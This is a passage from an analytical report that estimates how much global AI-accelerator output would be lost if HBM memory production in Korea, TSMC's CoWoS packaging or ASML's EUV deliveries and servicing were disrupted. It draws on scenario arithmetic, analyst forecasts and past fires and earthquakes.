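The scenarios need each firm's share of HBM, and shares of shipments suit this purpose better than shares of revenue. Samsung was negotiating about $4 or more per gigabit for its HBM4 while some of SK Hynix's went for a little over $3, so revenue overstates how much of the physical supply Samsung provides. Counterpoint's forecast of shipment shares, which the brokerage Eugene Investment & Securities cites, is as follows:

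| Firm | 2026 | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 47% | 39% |
| Samsung | 32% | 40% |
| Micron | 20% | 21% |

Samsung and SK Hynix seem to have had nearly equal shares by late 2026, so the scenarios below give them 40 percent each and Micron 20 percent.

All the arithmetic is illustrative. It assumes that HBM is the limiting part throughout, that accelerator makers hold no unusual buffer stock of it, and that each accelerator keeps the same amount of memory. It also assumes that Micron adds no HBM output for six months, because extra wafers take months to become finished, approved stacks, and then raises output steadily until it has doubled after a year. This last assumption is a guess, and probably a generous one, since Micron already runs its plants close to full capacity and would have to divert wafers from other products.

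| Scenario | HBM supply lost | Lag before accelerator shipments fall | What Micron could add | Loss as a share of one year's accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Korean firm loses half its HBM lines for three months | 20% | About 8 weeks, longer if only the wafer fab stops | Nothing in time | 5% |
| All Korean HBM production stops for three months | 80% | About 8 weeks, if stacking stops too | Nothing in time | 20% |
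| Korean HBM exports stop for a year | 80% | About 8 weeks | 5% of normal world supply, averaged over the year | 75% |

The 5 percent loss in the first scenario depends on which firm has the accident. With Counterpoint's 2026 shares, the loss would be 5.9 percent if SK Hynix were hit and 4 percent if Samsung were.

The undamaged firms could make up the lost HBM by moving wafers from commodity DRAM to HBM as soon as they heard about the accident, though the extra stacks would arrive after the damaged plant had reopened. Raising world HBM output by 5 percent for a year would replace everything lost. In that case the first scenario would mostly delay accelerators from one year to the next.

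In the second scenario, accelerator makers could use only Micron's HBM, and only in products for which they have already approved it. The 20 percent figure also assumes that every Korean line restarts at full speed on the day the stoppage ends, which is unlikely. If output climbed steadily back to normal over another three months, the loss would grow by 10 percent of a year's accelerators, to 30 percent in all.

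In the third scenario, Korean plants could keep running and store their finished HBM stacks. Accelerator makers would need spare packaging capacity to catch up once exports resumed. The Japanese broker Nomura expects TSMC to have capacity for about 2 million CoWoS wafers in 2027 but to produce only 1.81 million because of shortages of HBM and other parts, according to 杨 (2026), in *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*. That leaves room to package roughly 10 percent more than normal. At that rate, the industry would need about eight years to use up the stored HBM, and most of it would be obsolete long before then.

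A halt to all Korean memory exports would also remove about two-thirds of the world's DRAM by revenue, including the ordinary memory in the servers that hold the accelerators. Each processor socket in a Rubin rack has 1.5 terabytes of this memory. Under the fixed-recipe rule, a shortage of ordinary memory does not add to the loss as long as HBM remains scarcer, but it would make the disruption harder to work around. A 75 percent loss for a year is close in size to the loss of Taiwan, so it is hardly a partial shock, and a forecast should not treat it as routine.

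### What could cause losses of this size

Strikes are probably the least damaging of the plausible causes of a disruption. Samsung reported no loss of production from the first strike in its history, in July 2024. Its labour dispute in 2026 did not obviously reduce its HBM supply either. Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose from 21 percent in the first quarter to 33 percent in the second, and its HBM4 sales more than tripled in the third.

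Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) reports that the company's revenue set a record for the fourth quarter running. Rising prices can hide a fall in output, so Samsung's gain in market share is better evidence, since prices rose for its competitors too. The gain shows that this dispute did nothing on the scale of the first scenario, but it doesn't rule out a strike stopping a fab. If a more ordinary strike cut one Korean firm's HBM output by 10 percent for two weeks, the world would lose about 0.15 percent of a year's accelerators.

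Even a brief power failure can ruin wafers that are partway through production. When the power failed for about a minute at Samsung's Hwaseong site on 31 December 2019, some lines took two or three days to restart. The output lost depends mainly on how many wafers are ruined. If a wafer spends three months in a fab, the fab holds about three months of output at any time, so a power cut that ruined everything at a site with half of one firm's HBM would lose as much output as the first scenario. Many wafers survive, however, so the loss is likely to be a small fraction of that.

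Stopping both Korean firms at once takes a larger event, which could be a national grid failure or an interruption to helium imports that outlasts the firms' reserves. A military crisis is the most obvious route to the second scenario, and it could turn into the third if shipping stopped for a long time. It might also coincide with a crisis over Taiwan, and a forecaster who counted the two separately would then count some of the lost chips twice.

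An export dispute would more likely stop some shipments than all of them. Korean HBM goes to several countries, including Malaysia, which received 22 percent of it by export value in September 2026, according to 권. South Korea also depends heavily on chip exports, so it is unlikely to ban its own memory exports for a year. The third scenario is best treated as an upper limit on the loss from a dispute.

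### The 2013 fire in Wuxi

The closest precedent for the first scenario is a fire on 4 September 2013 at SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China. The plant made about half of the company's DRAM and somewhat more than a tenth of the world's. SK Hynix restarted part of the plant within days but did not restore its earlier output until around the turn of the year. Spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, rose by about a fifth within days and continued to climb that month. The company's revenue in the last quarter of 2013 was nearly a fifth lower than in the previous quarter, despite higher memory prices.

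The first scenario seems somewhat too severe for a fire, because the Wuxi plant came back gradually instead of staying shut for a fixed period. If a Korean firm lost half of its HBM lines and restored them at a steady pace over four months, it would lose an average of a quarter of its output over a third of a year, or about 8 percent of its annual output. At a 40 percent market share, the loss would be 3.3 percent of the world's HBM for the year, compared with 5 percent in the table.

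In other ways a fire today would be worse. Wuxi made commodity DRAM, which is largely interchangeable, so a PC maker that could not get it from SK Hynix could buy from Samsung or Micron if it paid enough. HBM is not interchangeable in that way, and in late 2026 the other suppliers had no unsold HBM to offer. The 2013 price rise is also a poor guide to today, because Samsung and SK Hynix sell much of their memory under long-term contracts, and TrendForce estimates that price caps in such contracts apply to about half of all DRAM purchases.

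### How designers stretched scarce memory in 2026

The scenarios assume that each accelerator keeps its usual amount of memory. However, in August 2026 Nvidia was testing versions of Rubin Ultra, its next top-end accelerator, with much less memory than planned, according to *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026). An accelerator with less memory can hold less of a large model, so cloud companies may need more accelerators to run the same model.

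SK Hynix confirmed in October that some unnamed customers were moving from stacks of 12 DRAM dies to stacks of 8. It told investors that these customers wanted to build more accelerators from a limited supply of HBM (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The company expects larger dies in HBM4E to make up for a good part of the lost capacity per stack.

Switching from 12-die to 8-die stacks yields 50 percent more stacks from the same dies, since 24 dies make two stacks of 12 or three stacks of 8. In the third scenario, this would raise the share of normal accelerator output that Micron's HBM could support from 25 percent to 37.5 percent, although each accelerator would have a third less memory if the dies stayed the same size.

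The full saving may not be available in a disruption, for two reasons. First, redesigning a product takes time. Nvidia was testing these designs well before Rubin Ultra was due to go on sale, and a three-month stoppage would be over before a new design was ready. Second, customers have already started to switch to 8-die stacks. If most accelerators use them by the time a disruption happens, the saving will already be part of normal output.

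### Nomura's cut to the Rubin forecast

Rubin's slow start in 2026 shows how a real parts shortage appears in the data. In November Nomura cut its forecast of Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips for 2026 from about 2.02 million to 1.63 million, or 19 percent. It cut its forecast for NVL72 racks, which hold 72 accelerators each, only from 62,000 to 60,000, or 3 percent. It also raised its 2027 rack forecast from 66,000 to 75,000, as EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reports.

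The two cuts for 2026 can be reconciled because 60,000 racks hold 4.32 million accelerators, and Rubin can fill fewer than half of those places. Most of the rest are presumably chips from the previous generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. If every Rubin chip went into an NVL72 rack and Blackwell filled the other places, Nomura's revision would raise its implied forecast of Blackwell sales by about 250,000 chips.

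Neither the 19 percent nor the 3 percent measures the lost computing power. Dylan Patel puts Rubin at about three times the performance of Blackwell. Using that ratio, and the same assumption about the racks, gives an illustrative estimate:

| 2026 forecast | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin chips | 2.02m | 1.63m | −19% |
| NVL72 racks | 62,000 | 60,000 | −3% |
| Implied Blackwell chips | 2.44m | 2.69m | +10% |
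| Implied compute, in Blackwell equivalents | 8.5m | 7.6m | −11% |

Counting only Rubin chips would overstate the loss, and counting racks would miss most of it. A disruption at a memory maker would cause the same problem, because accelerator makers would probably keep selling whichever older chips they still had the parts for.

Not all of the 11 percent is due to memory. Nomura blames poor HBM4 yields, limited packaging capacity at TSMC and the difficulty of cooling the new racks. Changing over to a new product would slow deliveries even if every part were plentiful. People in the Korean chip industry also mention poor substrate yields, according to 이 (2026), *엔비디아 루빈 공급망 '이중 병목'설…삼성·SK HBM4에 두산 기판 소재까지*.

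SK Hynix disputes the claim about yields, saying that its HBM4 yields have beaten its targets and that it is delivering on the schedule it agreed with its main customer. Both accounts could be true if another supplier has the problem, or if Nomura's information is older. Causation can also run the other way, since a delay to Rubin for some other reason reduces the amount of HBM4 that memory makers can ship.

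Under the assumptions above, the whole delay reduced 2026 compute in NVL72 racks by 11 percent, so memory's effect was at most 11 percent. If memory caused half of the drop, its effect was 5 to 6 percent, about the size of the first scenario.

Nomura describes the Rubin revision as a matter of timing, and its combined forecast for 2026 and 2027 rose from 128,000 racks to 135,000. Much of that increase comes from higher expected demand, especially from SpaceX, so it is weak evidence that accelerator makers can always make up lost output. If Samsung and SK Hynix have already sold all their HBM for 2027, a rack that slips into that year needs memory that would otherwise have gone into another rack. In that case, delayed racks add to the 2027 total only if the memory makers produce more HBM than planned.

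## Estimating the loss from a halt in advanced packaging

Packaging lines join logic dies to HBM stacks, so a halt there stops accelerator production even when both parts are plentiful. The four largest designers used about 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025. The number of accelerators lost in a halt would depend on how much capacity the halted site has and whether others have spare lines.

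### How CoWoS joins dies and memory

The wiring on an ordinary circuit board is too coarse to carry all 2,048 data lines of an HBM4 stack to the processor. TSMC therefore builds an interposer with much finer wiring on a 300-millimetre wafer. It sets the logic dies and HBM stacks on top and heats the assembly three times to melt the tens of thousands of tiny solder bumps that connect them to the interposer. It then fills the gaps under the dies with resin, cuts the wafer into packages and mounts each one on a substrate.

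半导体行业观察's *谁在抢CoWoS？* describes three versions of the CoWoS interposer. CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of wiring in an organic material. CoWoS-L, now the most common, also uses organic material but adds small silicon bridges where dies exchange data, which makes large packages cheaper and less likely to warp. A halt would affect the versions differently because other companies have more experience with the simpler ones.

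Engineers measure package size in reticles of 858 square millimetres, the area of the largest printable die. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the company was making 5-reticle packages in volume and developing packages of 9 and 14 reticles. Larger packages hold more dies and memory, but fewer fit on a wafer, and because wafers are round, more of the edge is wasted.

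The number of packages per wafer can fall faster than package area grows. If packages are square and the saw cuts run straight across the wafer, a 300-millimetre wafer holds nine packages of 5.5 reticles but only two of 14 reticles, so increasing the package area by a factor of about 2.5 cuts the number per wafer by a factor of 4.5. Real layouts may hold fewer packages. In *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積*, 黃 (2026) says only about 45 percent of the wafer's area ends up in packages, which would mean about seven packages of 5.5 reticles.

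TSMC plans to reduce the waste with CoPoS, a process that uses square panels instead of round wafers. A panel 310 millimetres on a side would hold sixteen of the 5.5-reticle packages. TSMC is aiming for pilot production in mid-2027 and full production in 2028 or 2029, so CoPoS will not help with a disruption before then.

Capacity measured in wafers therefore overstates growth in the number of accelerators. If capacity rose by 86 percent while the average package doubled in area, TSMC would make slightly fewer packages, though each would have more computing power.

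### Capacity from 2023 to 2028

The figures below are estimates by analysts and suppliers, and those from 2026 onwards are forecasts.

| Date | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce, June 2026 |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Chen, July 2026 |
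| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI, September 2026 |

The 2026 figure comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), which relays estimates from Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*. Later estimates for the end of 2026 fall within the same range. 黃 gives 120,000 wafers a month, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000. The 2027 figure is weaker because *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes it to market chatter. It fits Nomura's forecast of about 2 million wafers of capacity over 2027, though, since a steady rise from 130,000 to 200,000 a month would total 1.98 million.

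According to the same TrendForce report, outside packagers (firms that package chips made by others, the largest being Taiwan's ASE) were due to add another 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of capacity. That would bring the industry total close to 200,000. TrendForce also reports that TSMC has been sending these firms mainly products with simpler wiring layers, although they have begun to take on the harder step of attaching chips to the interposer.

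TrendForce's June report put CoWoS supply about 20 percent below demand, with the shortfall narrowing to about 10 percent by the end of 2026 and further in 2027. Morgan Stanley's demand estimates, cited by 半导体行业观察, allow a rough check. If TSMC's capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026, it could process about 1.2 million wafers over the year, 13 percent short of the 1.38 million that customers wanted. In theory, outside packagers could fill that gap, but only for packages they can make.

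Packaging capacity can fall short of orders without limiting output. Nomura expects some of TSMC's 2027 capacity to stand idle for lack of HBM and other parts. Both that estimate and the estimated shortfall can be right if customers have ordered more packages than they will have memory to fill. The loss from closing a site depends heavily on whether packaging or the supply of other parts was limiting output.

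### A site with a quarter of TSMC's capacity closes for two months

This illustrative scenario assumes that capacity stays at its end-of-2026 level for a year, with 130,000 wafers a month at TSMC and 55,000 at outside packagers. The closed site handles a quarter of TSMC's wafers, or 32,500 a month. It loses no half-finished packages and returns to full speed after two months. Every wafer contributes equally to accelerator output.

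A site of that size is realistic. TSMC's AP8 plant in Tainan, a converted display factory, should pass 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, according to the industry blog Borecraft in *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*. That would be nearly a third of the company's total.

The closure removes 65,000 wafers of packaging. The share of accelerators lost depends on what the rest of the industry can do:

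| Assumption | Output lost while the site is closed | Loss as a share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|
| Only TSMC's lines count, and all are full | 25% | 4.2% |
| Outside packagers also count, and all lines are full | 17.6% | 2.9% |
| Outside packagers also count, and HBM limits output, leaving room to package 10% more | 9.3% | 1.6%, falling to about zero after two more months |

The first row is the better estimate for Nvidia's top accelerators if outside packagers cannot package them. The percentage in the second row is smaller only because the industry total includes outside packagers, which makes the closed site a smaller share of it. Outside packagers still replace none of the lost work in that row.

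The first two rows are the same whether the packaging shortage is 20 percent or 10 percent, because every line is already full and no one can take over the closed site's work. Customers at the back of the queue wait longer under the larger shortage, but the halt reduces accelerator output by the same amount.

In the third row, the other lines take over part of the work, and HBM and logic dies that can't be packaged yet go into storage. Once the site reopens, the industry can package 10 percent more than normal and clears the backlog in just under two months. A forecaster who thought the second and third rows equally likely would expect a loss of about 1.5 percent of a year's output.

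A fire would reduce output more than a simple closure, because it would also destroy the packages on the line. If the site held a month of half-finished work, destroying it would add 1.5 percent of a year's output to the loss. Spare packaging capacity could not recover this, because the HBM inside those packages would be gone.

Because of the 8-week packaging lag, a closure that began in November would mostly reduce the following year's shipments.

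### What the 2024 and 2025 earthquakes did to TSMC

Two earthquakes give some evidence about shorter stoppages. The first, a magnitude 7.2 quake on 3 April 2024, was Taiwan's largest in 25 years. TSMC said in the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024) that more than 70 percent of its tools were running again within 10 hours and all of them by the end of the third day. Chen and Lin reported that the 10-hour figure was above 80 percent at newer fabs. The fabs kept their power and had no structural damage, and the EUV machines were unharmed.

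TSMC had to scrap some wafers after the earthquake but expected to recover most of the lost production within the quarter. It estimated that the earthquake would reduce gross margin by about half a percentage point. On revenue of about $20 billion, that is $100 million, close to its separate estimate of a NT$3 billion ($92 million) loss after insurance. Revenue for the quarter reached $20.8 billion, above the top of the range TSMC had forecast two weeks after the earthquake.

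The second earthquake, of magnitude 6.4, hit southern Taiwan on 21 January 2025, and aftershocks followed through the Lunar New Year holiday. TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025) says normal production resumed within a few days. The earthquake cost more than the first, at NT$5.3 billion after insurance. TSMC (2025) told investors to expect first-quarter revenue near the bottom of its guidance range of $25 billion to $25.8 billion.

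Moving from the middle of that range to the bottom implied a loss of about $0.4 billion, or 1.6 percent of the quarter's revenue. That is roughly a day and a half of output, or 0.4 percent of a year's. TSMC did better than this, finishing the quarter with revenue of $25.5 billion. *TSMC tempers outlook on quake loss as AI concerns persist* (The Edge Malaysia, 2025) reported that the company also kept its full-year outlook.

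These cases suggest that a stoppage of a few days is too small to need its own entry in a forecast, but they are much weaker evidence about a two-month closure. TSMC could make up the lost production because it had some spare capacity, which a full line would not have. Neither earthquake seriously damaged buildings or critical tools, and one that did could cause far larger losses.

Revenue is also a poor measure of a packaging halt. A CoWoS wafer sells for about $10,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026). The 65,000 wafers in the scenario would bring in about $650 million, or 1.2 percent of the revenue that TSMC forecast for the last quarter of 2026. If the lines were full, the closure would cost TSMC little in packaging fees but reduce the world's annual accelerator output by up to 4.2 percent.

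### Alternatives to CoWoS

Customers who could not get CoWoS in 2026 had several alternatives. Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) sets small silicon bridges into the substrate under the edges where dies meet, so it needs no interposer wafer. AMD's Elevated Fanout Bridge also uses small bridges in place of a full silicon interposer. Outside packagers assemble it on standard substrates, and AMD used it in 2021 for its MI250X accelerator.

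Both methods avoid the problem of fitting large packages on round wafers. The Borecraft post *AMD scales bridge packaging to route around TSMC's CoWoS bottleneck*, citing company statements and trade press, reports that AMD plans to use its bridge packaging alongside CoWoS and has committed more than $10 billion over three years to suppliers in Taiwan. AsiaAI.FYI lists Amkor, an American packaging firm, and UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, as further options for Nvidia and the cloud companies.

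How much other packaging suppliers would help after a sudden halt depends on how far customers have already moved to them. 黃 argues that most of the reported switching is meant to show that customers have spread their risk, and that testing a new packaging process and reaching volume production takes at least two to three years. Samsung's packaging has less of a track record in mass production, and Intel's limited capacity for its Foveros stacking process goes mostly to its own products.

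Wei said in October 2026 that no company other than TSMC was making 5-reticle packages in volume, as far as Wei knew. TSMC has an interest in that claim, but customers were still queuing for CoWoS, which supports it. An accelerator designed for CoWoS cannot move to EMIB during a two-month closure, because the die's connections and the substrate would have to change. A forecaster should count only the alternative lines that already make the product in question.

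Outside packagers' lines were busy too. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reports that these companies were raising prices by July 2026 as shortages spread. This supports the second row of the scenario table, in which outside packagers add to total capacity but have no spare capacity.

### Substrates limit every route

CoWoS, EMIB and AMD's bridges all need a substrate, and high-end substrates use layers of an insulating film called ABF. Borecraft's AMD post says three Taiwanese makers, Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus, had sold out of ABF substrates, with orders into 2028 and 2029. Substrate yields had already come up as a possible reason for Rubin's slow start.

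Some substrate materials are also in short supply. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported in April that the CoWoS shortage had spread to production equipment, substrates and packaging materials. According to a fuller version of the release, carried by I-Connect007, Nvidia had reserved CoWoS capacity, substrates and T-glass early. T-glass is a glass cloth that expands little when heated, which helps keep substrates flat. Google was slower to secure critical components, and the resulting shortages held back its products.

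Opening more bridge-packaging lines adds no accelerators as long as substrates are the limiting part. A halt at a CoWoS site would leave some substrates unused, but each substrate is made for one chip design, so AMD could not use Nvidia's spare ones. Even for the same design, substrates from different makers are not perfectly interchangeable. TrendForce notes that their mechanical and thermal properties differ, which complicates buying from several suppliers at once.

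Nvidia is paying to ease these shortages. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. Nvidia has reserved the new capacity, which arrives between 2027 and 2028, so other designers may not be able to use it in an emergency.

### Does packaging recover faster than the other chokepoints?

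One reason to expect a fast recovery is that TSMC has nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity each year since 2024, beating earlier forecasts. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported that capacity was expected to reach 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and the current expectation is 120,000 to 140,000. In 2026, TSMC's monthly capacity is growing by about 5,000 wafers each month. At that pace, it would add the equivalent of the lost site in six and a half months.

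Packaging lines cost less than logic fabs, do not depend on EUV machines, and can go into existing buildings, as they did at AP8. SK Hynix's M15X memory plant, by contrast, took about three years from the start of construction to reach full capacity.

The weakness in this argument is that the forecast already includes the new lines. If TSMC sent tools meant for a new plant to a damaged one, the damaged plant would recover sooner but the new plant would open later, and the total would fall short of the plan by the same amount. To catch up with the plan, TSMC would need extra tools. Chen's July report gave lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, and in October Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put them at eight months.

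Suppose, again for illustration, that a fire destroyed the tools at the same site, replacements took eight months to arrive, and output then recovered steadily over four months. If every other line were already full, the industry would lose about 15 percent of a year's output. With 10 percent spare capacity, it would lose about 7 percent before making up any of the lost production. Both losses are larger than the 5 percent loss from closing half of one Korean firm's HBM lines for three months.

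A packaging plant is probably the quickest major plant to rebuild, since a destroyed memory or logic fab would take years to replace. But a logic fab can recover sooner if its tools survive. After the 2024 earthquake, TSMC's logic fabs recovered all their tools in three days, whereas a packaging site that had lost its tools would still be waiting for new ones eight months later. The forecast should therefore depend on whether the tools survive.

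The other reason for caution is that most of this capacity is in Taiwan. TSMC operates or is building CoWoS sites in Zhunan, Chiayi and Tainan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes Chiayi county as having one of the world's largest advanced packaging bases. The January 2025 earthquake had its epicentre in the same county. TSMC plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad.

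ASE and the three substrate makers that had sold out are also based in Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona fabs do not yet solve the problem, because some of their wafers may still need packaging in Taiwan.

An earthquake or blockade large enough to stop several packaging sites would probably stop logic fabs as well. Under the fixed recipe the two losses overlap, because dies the fabs never made don't need packaging. A forecaster who already models the loss of Taiwan should therefore use the scenarios above only for events that hit one site, such as a fire, contamination or a local power failure.

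## Estimating the loss from a cutoff of EUV tools or servicing

A halt at a memory plant or packaging line reduces accelerator shipments within a few months, but stopping ASML's deliveries would only slow the growth of chip output, because fabs keep the EUV machines they have. If ASML also stopped servicing those machines, output would start to shrink.

### What an EUV machine does

The finest detail that a lithography machine can print depends on its light:

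smallest detail = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how much light the optics collect, and k, taken here as 0.3, depends on the fab's process. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, so they print details of about 43 nanometres. A standard EUV machine has an aperture of 0.33 and prints details of about 12 nanometres.

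Multiple patterning lets a fab print finer details with DUV by splitting one layer's pattern across several exposures. According to the *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report, a single EUV exposure needs fewer masks and process steps and improves yield.

EUV light is hard to make. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds a source that releases droplets of tin and hits each with three laser pulses, the last of which makes the tin emit EUV light. Glass would absorb this light, so mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss focus it. The light bounces off a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The machine exposes one small rectangle, moves the wafer, and repeats this dozens of times to finish one pass.

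As an EUV tool prints a layer, the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, accelerating at about nine times the force of gravity, according to Dylan Patel. Each layer must line up with the one below it to within about 3 nanometres.

### Why production grows slowly

A shortage of specialised parts and people at ASML and its suppliers limits the delivery of EUV machines more than money does. AI companies would gladly pay more for faster delivery. Patel estimates that the EUV machines behind one gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre that uses those chips costs about $50 billion.

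Zeiss, which makes about 18 mirrors for each EUV machine, is the clearest example. Building 65 machines a year takes nearly 1,200 mirrors, and a small flaw in the coating or curvature makes a mirror useless. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss can do this work. ASML then assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

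Patel also argues that the suppliers have not tried to expand much because they don't believe forecasts of AI demand, though this is becoming less true. According to longform.social, an investment commentary that draws on ASML's annual report, ASML's loans to Zeiss for new equipment and buildings reached €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, up from €1.4 billion a year earlier. ASML considers a second source for its EUV parts uneconomic, so problems at Zeiss would quickly affect ASML.

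ASML has announced faster growth than Patel expected in early 2026, when the forecast for 2027 was 80 machines. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 low-NA machines, the standard type with a numerical aperture of 0.33. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027, for a total of about 85, and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, for a total of about 110. If it makes both increases, ASML will reach Patel's 2030 figure of a little over 100 two years early.

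In October ASML said that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that it wanted to go beyond the second 30 percent, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers had already asked about ordering machines for 2029 and 2030.

ASML plans to fit the growth announced in July into its existing clean rooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). That growth therefore does not depend on the second Eindhoven campus, where construction began in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

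ASML has missed a target like this before. In 2022 it aimed to have capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, which SemiAnalysis doubted at the time in *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*. ASML booked sales of only 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. Weak demand could explain a shortfall in those years but not in 2027, so if ASML misses its new targets, the more likely cause is a supplier that can't keep up.

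Four of the 48 machines sold in 2025 were high-NA models, which have a numerical aperture of 0.55 and print finer details. Intel has begun using them in volume production of some processor layers, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). They are in addition to the 65 low-NA machines, but are too few to change a forecast for the next two years.

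### Checking the 200-gigawatt ceiling

Patel combines the number of machines with the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips to estimate the most AI compute the world could make in 2030. The steps are:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for 3 nm logic | 55,000 wafers × 20 passes | 1.1 million |
| Passes for 5 nm logic and DRAM | Patel's total of 2 million, less 1.1 million | 0.9 million |
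| Passes per machine per year | 75 wafers an hour × 90% uptime × 8,760 hours | 591,000 |
| Machines per gigawatt | 2 million ÷ 591,000 | 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5 |
| Machines at the end of 2030 | 250–300 today + about 430 deliveries | 680–730 |
| Ceiling | 700 machines ÷ 3.5 | 200 gigawatts a year |

The arithmetic is right. Patel does not break down the 0.9 million passes in the second row, but that total looks plausible. If a 5-nanometre wafer needs 10 to 20 passes, the 6,000 5-nanometre wafers take about 0.1 million passes, which leaves roughly five for each of the 170,000 DRAM wafers.

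The most doubtful input is the speed of 75 wafers an hour. ASML rates its newest low-NA machine at 220 and the previous model at 160. Rated speeds assume favourable conditions, and fabs often use more light per exposure to get a cleaner pattern, which slows the machine. Patel also says the calculation, for simplicity, leaves out speed improvements.

TSMC's 3-nanometre output offers a rough check. At 1.9 to 2.1 million wafers a year and 20 passes each, it needs about 40 million passes. At 75 wafers an hour that would occupy 65 to 71 machines, about a quarter of the world's total. At 220 an hour it would occupy fewer than 25. The remaining machines also have to serve TSMC's other advanced processes, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers, but it is hard to see why customers would be so short of EUV machines if the true speed were close to 220. A somewhat higher figure than 75 would still fit,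 and the ceiling rises in proportion:

| Average speed, wafers an hour | Machines per gigawatt | Ceiling with 700 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3.4 | About 205 GW a year |
| 110 | 2.3 | About 305 GW a year |
| 150 | 1.7 | About 415 GW a year |

EUV tools will probably process wafers faster by 2030, because brighter light sources shorten each exposure. ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in 2025, and Patel puts current sources at about 500 watts.

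The count of machines is slightly too high because it includes every machine delivered through 2030. heise online's *Lithography systems* notes that more than a year passes between the delivery of a machine for a new production line and the sale of its chips. Counting only machines delivered by the end of 2029 lowers the ceiling to 170–185 gigawatts.

ASML's faster expansion raises the ceiling only modestly. If it makes 110 machines a year from 2028 to 2030, the total at the end of 2030 rises to between 730 and 780, and the ceiling to about 215 to 230 gigawatts. The ceiling also assumes that phones and PCs get no EUV capacity. A forecaster could reasonably use 200 gigawatts as a central figure for the physical limit, with a range from about 150 to 400, but should expect actual accelerator output to be well below that limit.

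### If ASML stops delivering new machines

With 250 to 300 EUV machines installed and 70 to 80 delivered each year, a year without deliveries would prevent the installed base from growing by 23 to 32 percent. Each missing machine reduces chip output by about 0.3 gigawatts a year for as long as it is missing.

Suppose a fire stops ASML's production for the first half of 2027, and the company then resumes its planned pace. About 42 of the year's 85 machines arrive late, which removes the capacity to make about 12 gigawatts of chips a year. If AI would have received half of that capacity, accelerator output falls 6 gigawatts a year short of plan. The shortfall appears mostly from 2028 onwards and lasts until ASML can build faster than planned. ASML already expects to sell everything it can make in 2028, so it would have little room to catch up, and the halt in effect delays the growth of EUV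 capacity by six months.

The loss could also be zero. If memory makers lack clean rooms, or if packaging limits output in 2028, some of the missing machines would have stood idle anyway. Patel expects EUV machines to become the limit in 2028 or 2029, which is about when a halt in 2027 would have its effect.

Fabs would also lose upgrades if ASML's field engineers stopped work. In 2025 ASML brought machines already in customers' fabs up to the speed of its newest model, which is 37 percent faster than the previous one. If a fifth of all machines received an upgrade of that size each year, capacity would grow by about 7 percent, as much as 20 new machines would add. Demand is strong. Evertiq reports that service and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than ASML had forecast.

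ASML's list of risks suggests that deliveries might stop because the company has only a few factories, relies on single suppliers for some key components, and uses magnets made with rare earths. China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, but ASML had started preparing in early 2024 and saw no material effect on customers. China then suspended the restrictions until 10 November 2026. A fire or an accident at Zeiss, Cymer or ASML's main site therefore looks like a more serious threat than a shortage of raw materials.

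### If ASML stops servicing installed machines

A simple model of a servicing cutoff assumes that a constant proportion of the remaining capacity fails in each period:

K(t) = K0 × e^(−dt)

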